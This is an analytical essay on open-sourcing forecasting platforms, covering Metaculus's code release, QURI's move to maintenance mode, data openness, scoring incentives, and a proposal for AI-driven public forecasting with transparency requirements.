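Metaculus rewrote its whole site to make it open source. The old code dated from the site's launch in 2016, and Chevalier explained in *Predictions as public works project* that going open source required a fresh start. Chevalier announced the result on 7 October 2024 in *A Massive Rewrite, A Slate of Improvements, and Going Open Source*. The new code has a two-clause BSD licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it if they keep the copyright notice and disclaimer.

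Four months later, Metaculus (2025) reported that a third of its code contributors came from outside the organisation. A dozen organisations had copied the repository (the public store of the code), and others were asking how to run their own version. The project was still active in mid-2026, when the repository had recorded 5,913 changes, up from 5,589 earlier in the year.

These figures are better evidence of interest than of use. A third of the contributors may have written only a small part of the code, since an outsider who fixes one typo counts as much as an engineer who works on the site every day. Copying a repository takes one click, and there seems to be no public count of working websites built on Metaculus' code.

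The founder of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which makes open-source estimation tools, welcomed the move when Turan announced it, but expected the code to be one large block that others would struggle to run or reuse. He didn't know of anyone who had copied QURI's own web applications and run them. Another commenter replied that the code for one of QURI's smaller tools had been useful for fixing problems and building a reduced version of it. Metaculus' installation guide supports the founder's point, because a newcomer has to set up a database, a cache and two programming environments before the site will start.

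Simpler software may spread more easily. SocialPredict is an open-source prediction market for classrooms and small organisations with little or no budget. Kenyon College and St. Lawrence University taught classes with it in 2024. Its developers acknowledged that it had serious limits, including that a flaw in how it calculated positions could make the last person to bet take a loss.

Metaculus has opened its code, but it still restricts some data and controls how questions resolve. According to a guide to its data service, anyone with an account can download the individual forecasts, comments and scores for one question at a time, but only approved users can download a whole tournament. The guide still lists the Metaculus Prediction as proprietary. Under the competition rules, Metaculus decides how questions resolve "at its sole discretion". An outsider can therefore check how a forecaster's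 score was calculated and object to a resolution, but can't overturn it.

### Three premises for openness

The usual argument for open infrastructure starts from how little it costs to copy existing software. Another organisation can have it for almost nothing, and Metaculus still has its software after someone copies it. The same is true of a list of questions or a table of outcomes. But an organisation that copies the code still has to install it, secure it and find forecasters. Suppose preparing a platform's code for release cost $300,000, and each organisation that used the code saved $100,000. The savings would cover the cost once three organisations used it, and unused copies would not add to the savings.

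A second premise is that charity has already paid for much of the work. Coefficient Giving's grants, for example, helped to build Metaculus' platform. Donors who have paid to build something for the public have little reason to let its maker exclude people who can't pay for it. However, this argument applies only to what the grants funded. Metaculus also works for clients, and Turan reserved the right to sell closed products to businesses. Those sales might replace part of a future grant, so a donor who insists that everything be open should expect to keep paying.

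The remaining premise is that outsiders can detect bias. They can certainly detect some mistakes. Readers caught LEAP's misreported 23% by comparing the summary with the question the panel had answered, which required the text of that question but no software. The study of a million outcomes likewise required data but not the code of four websites.

If all three premises hold, the makers of grant-funded infrastructure should open it unless they have a specific reason not to. The argument is stronger for questions, forecasts and outcomes than for platform code, because more people can use them and they are more useful for detecting bias. Metaculus put a lot of work into opening its platform code. A donor that cares mainly about trust might get more for its money by paying for complete, well-organised records.

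### What openness leaves out

People can't tell from open code why a platform chose its questions. If a funder paid only for questions about AI accidents, an auditor would find nothing wrong in the software. Chevalier listed relevance among the conditions for a useful forecast and proposed that forecasters, officials and other interested people write questions together, partly in opposition to one another. A platform could also publish the questions it rejected, with reasons. Metaculus' software already has a "rejected" label for proposed questions, so the platform could keep such a list without a new system. The list would still omit questions that people chose not to propose because they knew who the funder was.

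#### Competitors and resellers

Rivals can use open work without contributing to it. Metaculus's licence allows a company to copy the code, improve it and keep the improvements secret. Some software firms have responded with the Business Source License, which lets everyone read the code but allows only certain users to run it freely until it becomes open source. CockroachDB, a database program, moved to that licence in 2019.

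Copied code is probably less of a threat to Metaculus, because a rival could set up the same website in a few days and still have no forecasters. Metaculus's data is easier to exploit. Apify's *Metaculus Questions Scraper* collects more than 50,000 Metaculus questions with their median forecasts, and its makers advertise it to hedge funds, among others. A fund that uses it benefits from volunteers' work and donors' money, but leaves just as much data for everyone else, including students and journalists, who can use the same tool. This free riding becomes a problem only if it drives away forecasters or paying clients.

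#### Answers in the training data

Published forecasting questions and their answers can end up in AI training data. Suppose a researcher tests an AI system on 1,000 old questions, and 300 of the answers were in its training data. If its Brier score (lower is better) is 0.20 on the other 700 questions and zero on those 300, its average is 0.14. It will appear to beat a group of people who scored 0.16, although it forecasts worse than they do.

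Researchers can avoid this by asking about events that haven't happened yet. *AI forecasting in 2026* compares Metaculus' professionals with AI systems on such questions. New questions take work to write and resolve, but Metaculus also runs two-week contests of about 60 questions that software creates and resolves from public sources such as economic statistics and search trends. Outsiders can check those answers without relying on anyone's judgment, though these contests can cover only subjects with frequently updated public data.

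An organiser who must keep questions secret until a test ends can publish a digital fingerprint of the file beforehand. Once the file is released, anyone can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that the questions weren't changed. The risk of leaks therefore justifies delaying the publication of some material, but seldom keeping it secret permanently.

#### Scores that people can play for

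Forecasters who can see the scoring rules can change how they forecast to score higher. One of Metaculus' leaderboards adds up each person's scores across questions, so someone who averages 20 points on 200 questions gets 4,000, while someone who averages 40 points on 50 questions gets 2,000. A person who wants to rank highly therefore has an incentive to answer more questions, even with less care. Metaculus chose this design because people who forecast often help make the community prediction more accurate.

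Keeping a bad scoring formula secret mostly hides it from people who might fix it. If the formula rewards volume, experienced users would soon notice, so the incentive to submit more forecasts would remain. A proper scoring rule still works when it is public, because it rewards honesty even from forecasters who know the formula.

Security is harder, because attackers can read open code too. Metaculus pays $200 to $2,000 to people who report flaws privately, which seems reasonable for a website where people compete mainly for reputation and modest prizes. But if a foundation promised to release $100 million when a forecast passed 50%, a flaw that let someone change the forecast would be worth far more than $2,000 to anyone who wanted the money.

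#### The bill for upkeep

Somebody has to keep the servers running, fix faults and answer users' questions. Metaculus partly pays for this by selling private versions of its platform, which clients can host themselves or have Metaculus host for them. A client with the technical skills could use the code for free, so the fee is mainly for convenience and support.

People who build programs on someone else's service have to update them when the service changes. Before the 2024 release, christian's *Updates to Metaculus API* warned users that the rewrite would rename or move many pieces of data and remove more than 20. The warning gave users time to test their programs, but an abandoned program that relied on the old format might have stopped working.

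### What survives at QURI

QURI's move to maintenance mode in 2026 gives some idea of what setbacks open-source tools can survive. Its founder started it in 2019 and made all its work open source. Its best-known products were Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for uncertain quantities; Squiggle, a programming language for the same purpose; and Metaforecast, a search engine for forecasts from many platforms. The founder left for an AI safety job at Google DeepMind, partly because he expected AI to advance quickly. Money was also a constraint, especially for computing.

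Guesstimate and Squiggle's website will keep running. They are cheap to maintain, and QURI has enough committed money to cover servers, software updates and legal costs for at least four years. QURI will review outside improvements when it can but won't develop anything new. If QURI closed, anyone could put a copy of Squiggle online, and people who had written models in it would not lose their work.

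Openness has helped Metaforecast less. The search engine updated its forecasts daily, using separate code for each platform that needed repair when the platform changed. The developers' to-do list included broken or outdated connections to Metaculus, Manifold and Good Judgment. Metaforecast had not worked for some time when QURI announced that it would formally end the project. Metaforecast had also supplied data to other people's programs, so its failure would have affected them too.

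The code still exists, and Nuño Sempere, who used to work at QURI, has a copy on his own server. A new team could start from it but would have to repair the connections and pay for hosting. The team might never recover the daily forecasts that nobody collected while the service was down. Those would have been valuable for studying how forecasts about AI changed on different platforms.

QURI is also closing Foretold, an older platform for forecasting with full probability distributions. Foretold's public project page still has a note that its makers are setting up a non-profit to support it in the long term. Although an open licence doesn't expire, plans to maintain a tool depend on people who may move on.

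After the announcement, one reader offered to take over QURI and expand it, at an estimated cost of $1 million over two years. The founder answered that there was hardly anything to take over. QURI had a simple brand and a small community, but no remaining full-time staff and little intellectual property, and it had struggled to raise much smaller sums. Because the code was open, a successor could use it without buying QURI, but would still need to find money and experienced people.

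When first funding a forecasting project, a donor could require it to deposit its questions, forecasts and outcomes with a university or library every year, in a format that ordinary software can read. The data would then remain available if the project's website closed, and the deposits would cost little compared with paying a team to keep the website running.

### Public forecasting built around AI

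A 2026 proposal recommends designing public forecasting for AI systems from the start, rather than adding them to a website made for people. Its author works at FutureSearch, which sells AI research and forecasts, but wanted grants to pay for this project so that investors' interests would not shape it.

Prediction markets and forecasting contests have to motivate people, who then duplicate each other's research and have little reason to share it. AI systems don't need prizes and, according to the proposal, could work as one research team, with some investigating parts of a hard question and others looking for flaws in the conclusions. The team would store each checked finding for later forecasts. Readers could start from a probability and follow links to the assumptions and original sources behind it, including records of searches that found no contrary evidence. The system would also publish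 its results in a form that chatbots could find, and AI systems would bring relevant forecasts into public debates.

The author tried a small version. It started with 12 broad questions about AI, such as whether AI will concentrate power and wealth, and produced narrower questions that could be forecast. The author selected 36 of these, and an agent running on Anthropic's Opus model divided each into ten research questions. Agents then researched the five most interesting sets and gave probabilities. The author rated the system 9 out of 10 for finding important questions, 7 for research, and 6.5 each for turning broad questions into forecastable ones and for the forecasts.

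Those marks are the impressions of the person who built the system, not scores against outcomes. The author also chose the most promising results at two stages, so the published examples are probably better than what the system would produce unaided. The question writer made some basic mistakes, often asking about outdated models or setting deadlines too soon to be interesting. The trial suggests the idea is feasible with human supervision, but it isn't evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

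AI progress is also hard to forecast. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September. AI systems now roughly match professionals on ordinary forecasting questions, but that doesn't show whether they can forecast AI itself.

#### What would have to be open

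A market offers some protection against a funder's agenda, because anyone who pushes the price away from the evidence can lose money to other traders. A coordinated team of AI systems has no such opponents unless its operator adds them. The proposal counts it as an advantage that AI systems follow instructions instead of their own interests, but this means a funder could slant every forecast with one sentence, such as "pay particular attention to severe risks". The instructions and the system's starting list of broad questions therefore need to be public.

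The operator should also publish every run. In the earlier example, a funder who published only the highest of five panels' forecasts could report 14.7% when the typical forecast was 10%. Hardly anyone could afford 100 panels, but running an AI system 100 times might be cheap. If its answers varied as much as the panels' forecasts did, the highest would average about 20%. A reader could check the instructions and sources for that one run and still be misled. To prevent this, the operator could publicly post each question, its instructions and the planned number of runs before the first run.

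Most AI forecasters combine a general model with a scaffold, a program that guides the model through research with prompts, tools and helpers. An operator can publish its scaffold, but it usually can't open a model that belongs to an AI company. That matters if the company would gain from a particular forecast, for instance about the need for regulation. Outsiders could partly check for bias by running the same scaffold with models from several companies. Metaculus has ranked 65 of its own bots that used different models with the same prompt, and it links to their code. If one company's model gave a 5% chance of an accident and the others gave 20%, readers would have reason to investigate the difference, but they wouldn't know which forecast was right.

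Public scaffolds are useful only if others can find and run them. Metaculus publishes a toolkit for building forecasting bots, but a listing by Ecosyste.ms recorded only nine copies of it in mid-2025. The makers of the most profitable systems have a strong reason not to publish theirs. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If he released the scaffold, rivals could make the same trades. A public system may therefore need grants even though private companies can build a good one, and the public version may be somewhat less accurate.

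The evidence behind a forecast matters most when nobody can score the result. The proposal would include questions whose answers may never become public, and conditional forecasts of a policy's effects can't be fully checked either. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI systems on conditional forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Success there would be encouraging, but an official would still need to examine the reasoning behind a forecast about a real licensing law.

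When questions do resolve, outsiders need the original forecasts and the rules for judging them. The Prediction Archive, a public database that uses AI to collect and grade tens of thousands of predictions, shows why. It ranked Tabarrok as the world's best individual predictor, which surprised him. In *The Prediction Archive* (2026), he advised readers not to take the numbers too seriously, because the AI sometimes seemed to count remarks about current events as predictions.

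The archive ranks people by a Wilson score, which rewards both accuracy and a large number of predictions. In its usual form, 80 correct predictions out of 100 earn 71%, while 9 out of 10 earn 60%. If an AI system mistook 100 safe remarks about the present for predictions, the person who made them would rise in the ranking without having foreseen anything. Anyone who could read the 100 remarks would see the mistake, which publishing the formula alone wouldn't reveal.
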